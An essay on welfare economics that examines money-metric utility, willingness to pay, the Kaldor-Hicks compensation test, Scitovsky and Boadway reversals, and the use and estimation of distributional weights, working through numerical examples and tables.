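Paul Samuelson popularised money-metric utility in 1974, as a way to study which goods go together in one person's consumption. He foresaw that economists would want to add up different people's figures and think that ethics supported maximising the total. "That would be an illogical perversion", he wrote. *Money-Metrics in Applied Welfare Analysis* (Schlee and Khan, 2020) quotes the passage in full. Economists added up the figures anyway, especially when studying taxes.

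Interest faded after Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson showed in 1988 that such sums can favour inequality. Suppose, for example, that a person needs one piece of furniture to live comfortably in one room, four pieces in two rooms, and nine in three. Extra furniture and unfurnished rooms are useless. If the reference price is 1 for both a room and a piece of furniture, the money-metric utility of someone with one furnished room is 1 + 1 = 2. With two furnished rooms it is 2 + 4 = 6, and with three it is 3 + 9 = 12.

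Ana and Ben both have these tastes and nine pieces of furniture each, and there are four rooms to share. Their money-metric utilities add up to 12 if each gets two rooms, and to 14 if one gets three and the other gets one, because each extra room raises a person's money-metric utility by more than the last. Schlee and Khan write that Blackorby and Donaldson proved we can rule out this kind of result at all prices only if each person's spending on every good rises in a straight line with income, which is rarely true.

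Schlee and Khan partly defend the money-metric total. They prove that if the reference prices are those of a competitive equilibrium, no feasible allocation has a higher total than that equilibrium. But a competitive equilibrium can arise when one person owns everything or when everyone starts with equal shares. The total is therefore a useful test of whether the economy is wasting something, but they agree with Samuelson that it has no ethical authority.

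### Who pays for the benefit?

Sunstein argues in *Willingness To Pay vs. Welfare* (2007) that whether WTP is a good guide to welfare depends on who bears the cost. He imagines a rule that would remove a 1 in 50,000 risk from drinking water at a cost of $50 per person, when the people it protects would pay only $20.

If those people have to pay the whole $50 through their water bills, each of them is worse off by $30, by their own ranking. This is true even if they are poor and would pay more if they were richer. Distributional weights don't help either, since a loss multiplied by any positive weight is still a loss. Sunstein says a government that thinks people are too poor should give them money, not make them buy safety at a price they would refuse. He thinks people commonly pay for their own protection in this way. Water companies generally pass their costs on to customers, and when American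 states introduced workers' compensation, non-union workers' wages fell by almost exactly the value of the new benefit.

Now suppose that the people protected pay only $5, a tenth of the cost, and the other $45 comes from the water company's profits or its employees' wages. The rule still fails the money test, because the total is still −$30. But each person protected gains $15, while other people lose $45 per person protected. By the formula, social welfare rises if a dollar to those who gain should count more than three times as much as a dollar to those who lose. With logarithmic utility and a utilitarian social welfare function, this holds if those who lose have more than three times the income of those who gain. Shareholders could well have that much more income, but the company's employees are less likely to.

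Sunstein applies the same reasoning to a disabled worker who would pay $20 for a change to her workplace that costs her employer $150. He argues that she may gain far more welfare than the employer and its customers lose. That is plausible, but it requires a dollar to add more than seven and a half times as much to her welfare as to theirs.

He also points out that people misjudge what will be good for them, so one person's WTP can be a poor measure of her gain even before it is added to anyone else's. One of his characters would pay $1 million for a holiday home in Aspen that she would hardly use.

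### How misleading can individual figures be?

In *Willingness to Pay* (2021), the legal scholar Oren Bar-Gill considers two policies that other people pay for, one benefiting only a richer person and the other only a poorer one. An official picks the policy whose beneficiary is willing to pay more. Bar-Gill estimates how much more utility the rejected policy could have produced.

With logarithmic utility, a person's WTP for a small benefit is roughly the gain in utility multiplied by their wealth. A richer person can therefore outbid a poorer one for a benefit that gives them less utility, by a factor of up to roughly the ratio of their wealth. In the United States, someone at the sixtieth percentile of wealth had about $170,000 and someone at the fortieth about $50,000, so the richer person can outbid the poorer one for a benefit up to about 3.4 times smaller. Between the seventieth percentile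 ($280,000) and the thirtieth ($19,000), the ratio is about 14.

Larger benefits make the error worse, because people can't pay more than they have. Bar-Gill's estimates reach about 17 for the first pair and 200 for the second. The 200 estimate is for a policy worth twice as much to the poorer person as everything her wealth can buy. Few policies are worth that much, so the lower estimates are a better guide to ordinary decisions.

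All of these numbers depend on the assumption that everyone gets utility from wealth in the same way. Bar-Gill acknowledges that this makes utility cardinal and comparable between people, so the numbers won't persuade anyone who shares Robbins's doubts about such comparisons. They help people who already accept rough comparisons judge whether the error is small enough to ignore, and it clearly isn't when wealth differs this much.

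Officials can reduce the error by using the average WTP for everyone, as American agencies do with the value of a statistical life. Again, whether this helps depends on who pays. Suppose a small cut in the risk of death adds 0.0005 to utility for both Ben, whose income is 200,000, and Ana, whose income is 20,000. Ben would pay 100 for it and Ana 10, for an average of 55.

- If taxpayers in general would pay 50 to protect either of them, an official using individual figures would protect Ben and not Ana. Using the average, the official would protect both.
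- If Ana has to pay the 50 herself, for instance through the price of a safer heater, an official using the average would require the safer heater, and she would pay 50 for something worth 10 to her.
- If protecting Ben costs him 80, an official using the average would refuse, although he would gladly pay.

For his second pair, Bar-Gill finds that a poorer person could pay more than nine times what the benefit is worth to them. Agencies don't always use one figure for everyone. The Department of Transportation puts a higher value on air passengers' time than on bus passengers' time because air passengers have higher incomes. This is reasonable if passengers pay for the faster service through their fares. If general taxes fund it, an hour saved for a bus passenger counts for less only because bus passengers are poorer.

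### Student prices and a different way of adding

Anyone who wants to count every unit of money equally still has to justify using money as the unit. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) shows that the choice of unit can change which option is judged better. Suppose Ana would pay 3 dollars for a concert ticket, Ben values a ticket at half a dollar, and we can either give Ana one ticket or give Ben 2 dollars. Measured in dollars, Ana would gain 3 and Ben 2, so we should give Ana the ticket. Measured in tickets, Ana would gain 1 and Ben 4, since he would swap 2 dollars for four tickets, so we should give Ben the money. Counting every dollar equally is therefore a different ethical rule from counting every ticket equally, even when people's preferences stay the same.

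Peitler and Schlag instead propose adding utilities. They set each person's utility at 0 for the worst possible outcome and 1 for the best, and use the person's choices among gambles to place the outcomes in between. They derive this rule from conditions close to Arrow's, but relax his requirement that a social choice between two options must ignore what people think of other options.

They apply it to a seller that has no cost per unit and can charge students and adults different prices. At a price of p, students buy 2,000 − 50p units and adults buy 7,000 − 100p. The seller earns most by charging students $20 and adults $35. If the law requires a single price, the seller charges everyone $30. The last three rows of the table give each group's surplus as a share of what it would be if the good were free, and the sum of the two shares.

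| | $20 for students, $35 for adults | $30 for everyone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students' consumer surplus | $10,000 | $2,500 |
| Adults' consumer surplus | $61,250 | $80,000 |
| Total | $71,250 | $82,500 |
| Students' share of their highest possible surplus | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Adults' share of their highest possible surplus | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Sum of the shares | 0.50 | 0.39 |

Total consumer surplus is higher with a single price. Under the rule that Peitler and Schlag propose, separate prices are better if there are as many students as adults. The single price is better if students make up less than about 29% of the buyers, because more people then gain from it.

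We can express the new rule as distributional weights. If the good were free, students as a group would have a surplus of $40,000 and adults $245,000. With equal numbers of students and adults, a dollar to a student therefore counts about six times as much as a dollar to an adult. At these weights, the students' loss of $7,500 from the single price outweighs the adults' gain of $18,750.

This weight does not depend on income. It would be the same if the students had rich parents and little interest in the good, and the adults were pensioners who badly needed it. The rule avoids the arbitrary choice between dollars and tickets, but it assumes instead that the distance from worst to best is equally important for everyone. This assumption is also an interpersonal comparison, and neither purchases nor gambles can show that it is true.

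The two rules would agree if adults shared their gain with students. Peitler and Schlag calculate that if adults paid students between $7,500 and $18,750, both groups would be better off with the single price. But sellers and governments rarely arrange such payments when prices change, and without them students lose.

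## Can a test of possible compensation avoid comparing people?

The adults in Peitler and Schlag's example could pay the students enough to leave both groups better off with the single price. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor argued that a policy is justified if such a payment is possible, even if no one makes it. If he was right, economists can recommend changes that hurt some people without deciding whose gains and losses matter more.

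Kaldor took his example from the Corn Laws, the British tariffs on imported grain that Parliament repealed in 1846. Repeal made bread cheaper and reduced the landlords' incomes. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, Roy Harrod had argued in 1938 that the community's gain exceeds the landlords' loss only if we treat everyone affected as equal in some sense, and Robbins thought economists had no scientific basis for doing so. Harrod wrote that if economists applied Robbins's point strictly, they could prescribe nothing, and the economist as adviser would be "completely stultified".

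Suppose repeal makes bread cheaper, which is worth 100 million to the people who buy it, and costs the landlords 80 million. The government could tax the buyers 80 million, give it to the landlords, and leave the buyers 20 million ahead. Some people could then be better off and nobody worse off, and Kaldor thought this settled the economic argument without any comparison of a buyer's satisfaction with a landlord's. He considered whether the government should actually pay the landlords a political question. He wrote that in the argument for free trade "the fate of the landlords is wholly irrelevant" (quoted in Glick and Lozada 2025, *The Flawed Welfare Foundations of Pro-Free Trade Arguments*).

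Under the compensation test, a change is an improvement if the gainers could compensate the losers and still gain, whether or not they do. Analysts usually apply the test by adding up everyone's compensating variation (CV), the money that would return each person to their original level of satisfaction after the change. If the total is positive, they conclude that the change passes.

Hicks adopted the test later in 1939 and thought it made welfare economics "immune from positivist criticism". But he worried more than Kaldor about the losers. Reformers had usually paid them nothing, so economic progress had "accumulated a roll of victims". Hicks held that whether to pay is a question of distribution, on which no principle could win general agreement. Still, he urged economists to consider every reform together with some way of compensating the losers, and to subtract from its gains any output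 lost through the taxes this would require. He expected this to lead them to reject many reforms with small gains.

### A change that passes in both directions

In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky found that a change and its reversal can both pass the compensation test. In a simple version of his example, Adam's utility is 2 for each unit of good A and 1 for each unit of good B, and Eve's is the other way round. These utilities are ordinal, and nobody has to compare Adam's with Eve's.

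| | Adam's goods | Eve's goods | Adam's utility | Eve's utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State x | 2 of A | 8 of A, 4 of B | 4 | 16 |
| State y | 4 of A, 8 of B | 2 of B | 16 | 4 |
| The goods of y, shared differently | 4 of A | 10 of B | 8 | 20 |
| The goods of x, shared differently | 10 of A | 4 of B | 20 | 8 |

Suppose we move from x to y. Adam gains and Eve loses, but he could give her his 8 units of B. They would then have utilities of 8 and 20, both higher than in x, so the move passes. Now suppose we move from y to x. Eve gains and Adam loses, but she could give him her 8 units of A. They would then have utilities of 20 and 8, both higher than in y, so this move passes too. An official who followed the test would therefore count both repealing a law and then reinstating it as improvements.

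The goods are shared out efficiently in both states. In x, Adam has no B to trade for Eve's A, and in y, Eve has no A to trade for Adam's B, so no swap in either state would help both of them. The contradiction arises because x and y contain different mixes of goods, and which mix is better depends on who gets most of it.

In 1940 Hicks proposed a version of the test that, as *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Just, Schmitz and Zerbe, 2012) explains, runs in the opposite direction. A change passes if no redistribution in the original state could have made everyone at least as well off as the change does. By Kaldor's version we should move from x to y, but by Hicks's we should stay in x, because redistributing the goods of x could give both people more than they have in y.

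Scitovsky's remedy was to count a change as an improvement only if the gainers could compensate the losers after it and redistribution in the original state could not have done as well. Neither x nor y is better by this double test, which removes the contradiction. But the verdict now depends on how people share the goods, even though the test was supposed to set distribution aside. Suppose we start from y and Adam gives Eve 5 of his 8 units of B, which leaves him with a utility of 11 and her with 14. Call this state z. Eve is still worse off than in x, but z passes the double test against x, because if we redistributed the goods of x and left Adam with 11, Eve could have at most 12.5. So z is better than x by this test and y is not, although z and y are two ways of sharing the same goods.

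Gorman (1955) showed that the double test can also rank policies in a circle. Suppose the government can choose among three policies, P, Q and R. The table gives the highest utility Eve could have under each policy if redistribution left Adam with a utility of 10, 20 or 30. Each policy's outcome without redistribution is in bold.

| | Adam has 10 | Adam has 20 | Adam has 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
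| Policy P | **31** | 20 | 12 |
| Policy Q | 32 | **21** | 10 |
| Policy R | 30 | 22 | **11** |

Under P, Adam has 10 and Eve has 31. Q passes the test against P because redistribution under Q could leave Adam with 10 and Eve with 32, while redistribution under P that gave Adam the 20 he gets under Q would leave Eve with only 20. In the same way, R passes against Q, and P passes against R, so an official who followed the test would keep moving from P to Q to R and back to P.

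Paul Samuelson concluded in 1950 that we have to look at every possible distribution of each state's goods, not only the actual ones. A state's utility frontier is the curve showing the highest utility Eve could have at every level of Adam's utility. By Samuelson's criterion, one state is better than another only if its frontier lies entirely outside the other's. In Scitovsky's example, the two frontiers cross where Adam and Eve both have a utility of 12. Eve can do better with the goods of y when Adam has less than 12, and with the goods of x when he has more, so we cannot rank the two states by this criterion.

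Samuelson's requirement never leads to a contradiction or a circle, but few policies meet it, and it is hard to check. He pointed out that national income figures do not show whether a policy meets it. In x, Eve holds both goods, so prices must match her tastes, with B costing twice as much as A. At these prices, the goods of x are worth 18 and those of y are worth 24. In y, Adam holds both goods and A costs twice as much as B, so the goods of x are worth 24 and those of y are worth 18. Each state therefore has the higher income at the other's prices. Even a policy that meets the requirement only makes gains possible for everyone, since the frontier could move outwards while Eve ends up with nothing.

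Just and colleagues argue that reversals almost never matter in practice. They are certainly right about one large class of cases. If a new technology lets the economy produce at least as much of everything, and people share the new goods efficiently, no redistribution of the old goods could make everyone better off than they are after the change.

They also argue that if the economy's production possibilities stay the same, a reversal can occur only with an inferior good, which people buy less of as they get richer. Scitovsky's example seems to contradict this. Both states contain 14 units in total, so they could come from an economy that can always produce one more unit of A by giving up one of B. Neither good is inferior, since at given prices Adam and Eve would never have to buy less of either good as they got richer. Just and colleagues measure everyone's gains in units of a single good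 in their proof. In units of B, Adam gains 12 and Eve loses 6 when moving from x to y, so only this move passes. In units of A, Adam gains 6 and Eve loses 12, so only the move back passes. The reversal occurs because Adam would compensate Eve with B and Eve would compensate Adam with A. At most, the proof rules out reversals when all compensation has to be in the same good.

Their better argument is that nobody should be choosing between x and y. If the economy can turn A into B, it should turn Eve's 8 units of A into 8 of B, which would raise her utility in x from 16 to 24 without making Adam worse off. Just and colleagues say that comparisons between two flawed states matter only where governments cannot reach a better one, but officials often face such a choice. In a later paper, *(Almost) Everybody Wins*, Zerbe and Scott accept that changes in the law, unlike most new technologies, can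 easily expand what the economy can produce of some goods and reduce what it can produce of others, which makes reversals possible again.

### Sums of money that are positive both ways

Analysts seldom work out how goods might be redistributed. Instead, they add up people's compensating variations. In 1974 Robin Boadway showed that this sum can be positive for both a change and its reversal, even when neither passes the compensation test.

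Suppose there is one unit of good A and one of good B, and B always costs 1. Adam spends three quarters of his income on A, and Eve spends a quarter of hers on it. If each has an income of 1, together they buy both goods when A also costs 1. If Adam's income is 2.5 and Eve's is 0.5, they buy both goods when A costs 2.

| | Equal incomes | Adam richer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price of A | 1 | 2 |
| Adam's income and goods | 1; 0.75 of A, 0.25 of B | 2.5; 0.9375 of A, 0.625 of B |
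| Eve's income and goods | 1; 0.25 of A, 0.75 of B | 0.5; 0.0625 of A, 0.375 of B |

Both states divide the same goods efficiently between the two people, so no redistribution in either state could make both better off than they are in the other. Moving from one state to the other therefore changes only the distribution, so the money total should be zero if it measures anything like efficiency.

Adam and Eve each start with an income of 1. A move then raises Adam's income to 2.5, cuts Eve's to 0.5 and doubles the price of A. At the new price, Adam needs 2^(3/4), or about 1.68, to be as well off as before, so his CV is 2.5 − 1.68 = 0.82. Eve needs 2^(1/4), or about 1.19, so hers is 0.5 − 1.19 = −0.69. The total is +0.13. If the move is reversed, Adam has 1 but would need 1.49 at the old price to be as well off as he was when he was richer, so his CV is −0.49. Eve has 1 and would need 0.42,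 so hers is +0.58. The total is +0.09. Both the move and its reversal are therefore improvements by this measure.

The apparent gain of 0.13 comes from treating prices as fixed. When A costs 2, people could get back to their original satisfaction by buying less A and more B than before. Adam would buy 0.63 of A and 0.42 of B, and Eve 0.15 of A and 0.89 of B. Together these baskets would cost 2.87, which is 0.13 less than their combined income of 3. But the baskets contain 1.31 units of B, and there is only one. If Adam tried to compensate Eve, the price of B would rise until no money was left over.

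For any move between two efficient ways of sharing the same goods, the sum of CVs is never negative, and it is positive whenever prices change and people switch goods in response. At the new prices, everyone could return to their original satisfaction by buying their old basket, and the old baskets together cost exactly as much as the new ones because they contain the same goods. Anyone who can reach their original satisfaction for less, by switching to goods that have become relatively cheap, adds to the total. Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson showed that the same holds when the economy also produces goods. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, describes Boadway's inconsistency as "the rule, not the exception". The money test is therefore worse than the compensation test it stands for, because it gives a contradiction whenever compensation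 in goods does, and sometimes when compensation in goods does not.

In *The Case against the Use of the Sum of Compensating Variations*, Blackorby and Donaldson (1990) concluded that the ethical judgements behind the sum are indefensible. They also found that the sum can be positive when the gainers could not compensate the losers, so it can reverse itself even when the compensation test does not. If the government can transfer money without affecting anyone's behaviour, they concluded, a positive sum is necessary but not sufficient for a change to pass the compensation test. They found that the sum avoids reversals and circular rankings only if people have almost identical tastes, with everyone's spending on each good rising in a straight line with income and everyone spending an extra unit of money in the same way.

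Real people do not meet this last condition, but The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law lists several situations in which the sum causes no logical trouble: there is only one good, relative prices stay the same, people do not switch to goods that become cheaper, or everyone has identical tastes and spends the same proportions on each good at every income. If Adam and Eve each spent half their income on A, for instance, giving Adam more of the total would not change the price, and the CVs would add up to zero.

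Benefit-cost analysis usually assumes that relative prices stay the same, which is close enough for a small project. Suppose that in Boadway's example Adam's income rises only to 1.15 and Eve's falls to 0.95, which raises the price of A by 10%. The false gain is then about 0.002, or 2% of what Adam gains, compared with 16% when the price doubles. An analyst can safely ignore this when valuing a cleaner lake, but perhaps not when valuing a large tariff or tax, whose purpose is to change prices. A small error in the gains can be a large error in the difference between gains and losses, as with deadweight loss.

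### Compensation that nobody pays

Even if every price stays the same and the calculation is consistent, a change that gives Adam 100 and takes 80 from Eve leaves her with 80 less, whether or not Adam could have paid her.

Glick and Lozada object to Kaldor's logic. Kaldor showed that repealing the Corn Laws and compensating the landlords would together be good, and concluded that repeal alone is good. But taking a car from a dealer and paying for it is good for both parties, and it does not follow that taking the car without paying is good. Such a taking can pass the compensation test, just as the taking in Dworkin's example of the book can increase wealth. Lozada (2021) points out that the result depends on how rich the thief is. If we ignore the effects on other people's behaviour, stealing a bicycle that its owner would sell for 200 passes the test when the thief would pay 300 and fails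 when he could pay only 50. According to Glick and Lozada (2021), in *The Erroneous Foundations of Law and Economics*, legal scholars adopted the compensation test because almost every lawsuit has a loser, so judges can't decide cases by looking for Pareto improvements.

If we define the test strictly by what redistribution could achieve, a change that harms everybody can pass. Suppose Adam has 4 units of A and Eve has 4 of B, so that each has a utility of 8. A new policy raises output to 5 units of each good but gives all the B to Adam and all the A to Eve, which lowers each person's utility to 5. The policy passes because they could swap and each have a utility of 10. Lozada proves that any increase in output passes, however badly it is distributed. The money version avoids this because the CVs can't have a positive sum unless at least one of them is positive.

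Defenders can reply that the test was never a complete measure of welfare. Graaff (1989), in *Kaldor on Welfare*, thought it best regarded as a test of economic efficiency. To guard against contradictions, Graaff suggested calculating the possible compensation for an imaginary economy that produces a little less. Kaldor said that economists cannot determine which distribution of income is best for society. This is a reasonable position if economists report only that the gainers could compensate the losers, but it does not entitle them to recommend the change.

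If the government pays the compensation, the change is an ordinary Pareto improvement and needs no special test. If it doesn't, anyone who recommends the change has to judge that Adam's gain matters more than Eve's loss, or that it is fair to impose the loss on her. The possibility of payment therefore does not replace the comparison between people. John Chipman and James Moore similarly concluded in 1978, as quoted by Zerbe and Scott, that the new welfare economics "must be considered a failure" when judged by its aim of making prescriptions without value judgements.

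It is also often false that the gainers "could" compensate the losers. Zerbe and Scott report that finding the losers, working out what each has lost and collecting the money would often cost more than the project's net benefit. Econlib's *When Is a Change a Good Thing?* asks why the gainers haven't already struck a bargain with the losers if they could pay them and still come out ahead. There is often a good reason, since millions of bread buyers, for example, can't easily negotiate with thousands of landlords. But a defender of the test then has to show that what prevents a private bargain would not also prevent the government from arranging one.

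### Does the split between efficiency and equity depend on the unit?

Kaldor divides a change such as the repeal of the Corn Laws into two parts. The increase in the total is a matter of efficiency, and the payment to the landlords, which only moves money around, is a matter of equity. Ellerman (2014), in *On a fallacy in the Kaldor-Hicks efficiency-equity analysis*, argues that which part counts as efficiency and which as equity depends on the unit of measurement.

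He uses an example from David Friedman's textbook on law and economics. Mary has an apple that is worth 50 cents to her and a dollar to John, and he buys it for 75 cents. Measured in dollars, total value rises by 50 cents when the apple moves from Mary to John. The payment doesn't change the total, since a dollar is worth a dollar to anyone. Friedman concluded that value would rise by the same amount if John stole the apple.

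Value can also be measured in apples. John would swap a dollar for an apple, so he values the 75 cents he loses at three quarters of an apple. Mary would swap 50 cents for an apple, so she values the 75 cents she gains at one and a half apples. Moving the money therefore raises the total by three quarters of an apple. Moving the apple changes nothing, because both of them value it at one apple.

| | Change in the total in dollars | Change in the total in apples |
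| --- | --- | --- |
| The apple goes from Mary to John | +0.50 | 0 |
| 75 cents goes from John to Mary | 0 | +0.75 |

An economist who measured value in apples would advise John to give Mary 75 cents on grounds of efficiency, and would leave politicians to decide whether she should give him the apple. Ellerman thinks this undermines the whole method, because the claim that a dollar is worth a dollar to everyone follows from the choice of unit, not from any fact about Mary or John. If we measure value in a third good that doesn't change hands, such as nuts, the payment and the transfer of the apple will in general each change the total. We can then recommend only the whole exchange, including the payment, on grounds of efficiency.

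There are practical reasons to use money as the unit. Governments collect and pay it, people know its value, and few people trade in apples. That is a fair defence of money as a convention, as Harberger proposed, and Ellerman goes too far if he means that analysts who adopt the convention openly are making a mistake. But those analysts can't say that the increase in the total is a scientific fact and its distribution a matter of opinion, because the size of the total already depends on treating a unit of money as equal for everyone. The choice of unit can also change the verdict, as it did with Peitler and Schlag's concert ticket and Scitovsky's two states.

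### Do the gains even out over many projects?

Defenders of benefit-cost analysis can accept all this and still justify the practice, because someone who loses from one project may gain from the next. Hicks suggested in 1941 that if a community always followed the compensation test, almost everyone would probably be better off after enough time. Zerbe and Scott trace the idea back to Edgeworth and develop it into a replacement for the compensation test. They argue that governments should adopt every project whose benefits exceed its costs, because nearly everyone will then gain from the projects as a whole.

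This argument doesn't rely on hypothetical payments. If everyone comes out ahead, the programme is a Pareto improvement and we don't need to compare people. But whether everyone does is a factual question.

Suppose that each project gives 3 to one person and takes 2 from another, and that a coin toss decides who wins. On average, each person gains 0.5 per project. After 20 projects, about 13% of people are worse off than when they started. After 100 projects, only about 2% are. So the claim is right if luck decides who wins.

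Now suppose that Eve wins only 30% of the time, perhaps because she is poor and projects that benefit people like her rarely pass. She loses an average of 0.5 per project, and after 100 projects she has only about a 1% chance of being ahead. In this example, anyone who wins less than 40% of the time can expect to lose, and the loss becomes more certain as the government adopts more projects.

Zerbe and Scott tested the claim with simulations of up to 100 projects. Everyone paid for the projects in line with the US income tax, and the benefits went to people chosen at random. After about 20 projects, roughly 90% of the population had gained overall, and further projects hardly raised that figure. The remaining 10% were mostly people with high incomes, since the top tenth of taxpayers paid about 70% of the costs. When everyone instead paid the same amount, the whole population gained overall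 in most simulations. Even when errors in the analysis meant that 40% of the projects cost more than they were worth, an average of 78% of people still gained.

Zerbe and Scott then made winning less random by raising a person's chance of benefiting after each win and lowering it after each loss. When each win or loss changed a person's weight in the draw by less than 10%, at least 90% of people still came out ahead in 91% of the simulations. When it changed the weight by up to 30%, this was true in only 60% of them. With stronger effects the results varied widely, and Zerbe and Scott accept that we can't then assume nearly everyone gains.

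The simulations are good evidence that small departures from pure luck do little harm. They are weaker evidence about actual policy, because they assume that taxes are the only cost a project imposes, which keeps each person's loss on any one project modest. Many disputed policies impose large losses on a few people, such as those whose factory closes, and someone who loses a livelihood at 55 may not live long enough for gains from other projects to make up for it. The benefits are also unlikely to be random when analysts choose projects by willingness to pay. Zerbe and Scott acknowledge that more projects that help richer people will tend to pass, and that poorer people who bear the costs will be able to pay less for the next project, which could start a downward spiral. The users of recreation area B in Nyborg's example are in this position.

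Free trade, the policy Kaldor wanted to defend, is a hard case for the argument. Samuelson and Wolfgang Stolper proved in 1941 that, in a standard model, opening a country to trade lowers the real income of whichever input is scarce there compared with the rest of the world. Glick and Lozada apply this to American manufacturing around 1990, where labour was scarce and capital abundant. Economists have since replaced the model with more realistic ones, but if it is roughly right, each further cut in tariffs on labour-intensive goods hurts the same workers again. They can gain overall only if they get more from other policies than they have lost from trade.

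Zerbe and Scott suggest that officials could favour new projects that help people who have lost from past ones. This would make it more likely that nearly everyone gains. But officials would have to keep track of who has won and lost, and sometimes choose a project with a smaller total gain because of who benefits.

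## Should a poorer person's dollar count for more?

Zerbe and Scott's suggestion would require officials to remember who had lost from past projects. Analysts can instead account for distribution in the total by multiplying each person's gain or loss by a distributional weight. In Nyborg's formula, this weight is the person's marginal utility of income times the importance society attaches to their utility. A government that wants to use weights has to assign a number to this product for each income.

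### The formula

Analysts usually assume that each 1% rise in income lowers the marginal utility of income by about e%, however rich the person is. Marginal utility is then proportional to 1/y^e, where y is income. If society attaches the same importance to everyone's utility, a person's weight compared with someone on a reference income, usually the national median, is

weight = (reference income / person's income)^e

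Bernoulli's rule is the case where e = 1. If e = 0, every weight is 1, which gives the ordinary unweighted total.

If e is 1.4, someone on half the reference income has a weight of 2^1.4, or 2.64, and someone on twice the reference income has a weight of 0.5^1.4, or 0.38. A dollar to the first person therefore counts about seven times as much as a dollar to the second.

| Person's income | e = 0 | e = 1 | e = 1.4 | e = 2 |
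| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A quarter of the reference | 1 | 4 | 6.96 | 16 |
| Half | 1 | 2 | 2.64 | 4 |
| Equal to the reference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twice | 1 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Four times | 1 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

In an earlier example, a policy was worth 300 to Ben, whose income was 200,000, and cost Ana 200 out of an income of 20,000. With a reference income of 60,000 and e = 1.4, Ben's weight is 0.19 and Ana's is 4.66. His gain counts as 56 and her loss as 931, so the policy fails. A different reference income would multiply both figures by the same number without changing the result. The choice of reference income matters only if the analyst weights some items and not others, for instance by leaving the cost to taxpayers unweighted.

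Ana's dollar counts 10^e times as much as Ben's, so the policy fails if 10^e is more than 1.5, which happens when e is above 0.18. We don't need a good estimate of e to reject this policy. But if Ana's income were 150,000, the policy would fail only when e is above 1.41, so an analyst who used 1.3 would approve it and one who used 1.5 would reject it. Weighted analyses would be easier to judge if they always gave the value of e at which the result changes.

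The formula also works only for small changes. If Ana lost half her income, each dollar lost would matter more than the one before. With e = 1.4, she would lose about 60% more utility than the weight at her original income implies.

### What the weights assume

A value for e is a claim about cardinal utility. If Ana's utility is the logarithm of her income, e is 1. If it equals her income, e is 0, and if it is −1 divided by her income, e is 2. All three scales assign higher utility to higher incomes, so we cannot tell from her choices among riskless incomes which is right.

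Applying one formula to both Ana and Ben adds the assumption that two people with the same income get the same utility from an extra dollar. This interpersonal comparison is the assumption of equal capacity for satisfaction that Robbins wanted economists to state openly. The formula also depends only on income, though a dollar may matter more to someone with high medical bills or three children.

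Acland and Greenberg, in *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs*, separate two reasons for weighting. "Utility-weights" correct willingness to pay because a dollar does more for a poor person. "Equity-weights" express a belief that society should care more about a gain in well-being when it goes to someone badly off. Acland and Greenberg think economists can estimate utility-weights from evidence but should leave equity-weights to elected officials, because a single total that includes both would hide the trade-off from the officials responsible for it.

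Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, argues that economists have no neutral way to find out how fast Ana's own marginal utility falls, because they cannot objectively compare even the sizes of one person's gains.

In any case, the formula doesn't separate the two reasons. A weight of 2.64 for someone on half the reference income may mean that an extra dollar brings them 2.64 times as much utility. It may also mean that the dollar brings them twice as much utility, as Bernoulli's rule implies, and that society counts each unit of that utility 1.32 times because they are worse off. Officials who disagree about utility could therefore use the same weights.

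### Estimating e

Economists have inferred e from saving, risk-taking, taxes and surveys of life satisfaction.

If the interest rate is higher than people's rate of impatience, they gain by postponing some of their spending. They postpone less if extra spending loses its value to them faster. In the standard model, spending grows each year by the difference between the two rates divided by e, which measures how fast the value of extra spending falls as spending rises. If the difference is 3 percentage points and spending grows by 2% a year, e is 1.5.

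Gambles can be used to estimate e in a similar way. Suppose someone has an equal chance of an income of 20,000 or 80,000. If she would exchange this gamble for a guaranteed 40,000 but nothing less, e is 1. If she would accept as little as 32,000, e is 2. In practice, economists often estimate e from data on how much insurance people buy.

The tax method assumes that a government sets income tax so that everyone gives up the same amount of utility. In that case

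e = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) / ln(1 − average tax rate)

For someone who pays 20% of her income in tax and 30% on the next pound she earns, e is 1.6. If everyone pays the same percentage, e is 1, as under Bernoulli's rule.

Finally, economists compare how satisfied people at different incomes say they are with their lives, as Richard Layard and colleagues did in 2008. Ben Groom and David Maddison applied the other methods to Britain. The *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), an independent report for HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, brings the results together.

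| Method | Estimate of e for Britain | What else the estimate may reflect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saving | 1.58 | A wish for steady spending, limits on borrowing |
| Insurance | 2.19 | Dislike of risk, misunderstanding of contracts |
| Income tax | 1.52 | Work incentives, political bargaining, concern for the poor |
| Life satisfaction | 1.32 | How people use the survey's scale |

Groom and Maddison combined the British estimates and got 1.53, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.44 to 1.61. Pooling 158 American and British studies, most of them about saving, gives a similar mean of 1.61, with an interval of 1.18 to 2.05.

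These intervals show how precisely we know the average, not how much the estimates vary, so they make the evidence look more consistent than it is. In the larger collection, about 14% of the estimates from saving are negative, which would mean that an extra dollar matters more to people the richer they are. Another 26% are above 5. Studies published since 2000 average about 1.1, against 1.9 for older ones, but this difference is not statistically significant after controlling for other differences between the studies.

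The methods may also measure different things. Someone who would exchange the gamble for 32,000 may get little from income above that level, or she may dislike uncertainty. Hammitt explains why her choices cannot distinguish these explanations. If she always picks the gamble with the highest average of some utility function u, she also picks the one with the highest value of any increasing function of that average. Her well-being from an income she is sure to receive could therefore be u or any increasing function of u. To equate u with well-being, we must also assume that she is indifferent to risks in her well-being. The philosophers Matthew Adler and John Broome accept this assumption. Choices about saving raise the same problem, since they may show how much someone wants a steady income over time instead of how much each dollar adds to her well-being.

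Tax rates are, at best, evidence of how much a government values a dollar for people with different incomes. This is an advantage for anyone who thinks of weights as a statement of public values, but a defect for anyone who wants to correct WTP without adding an ethical judgement.

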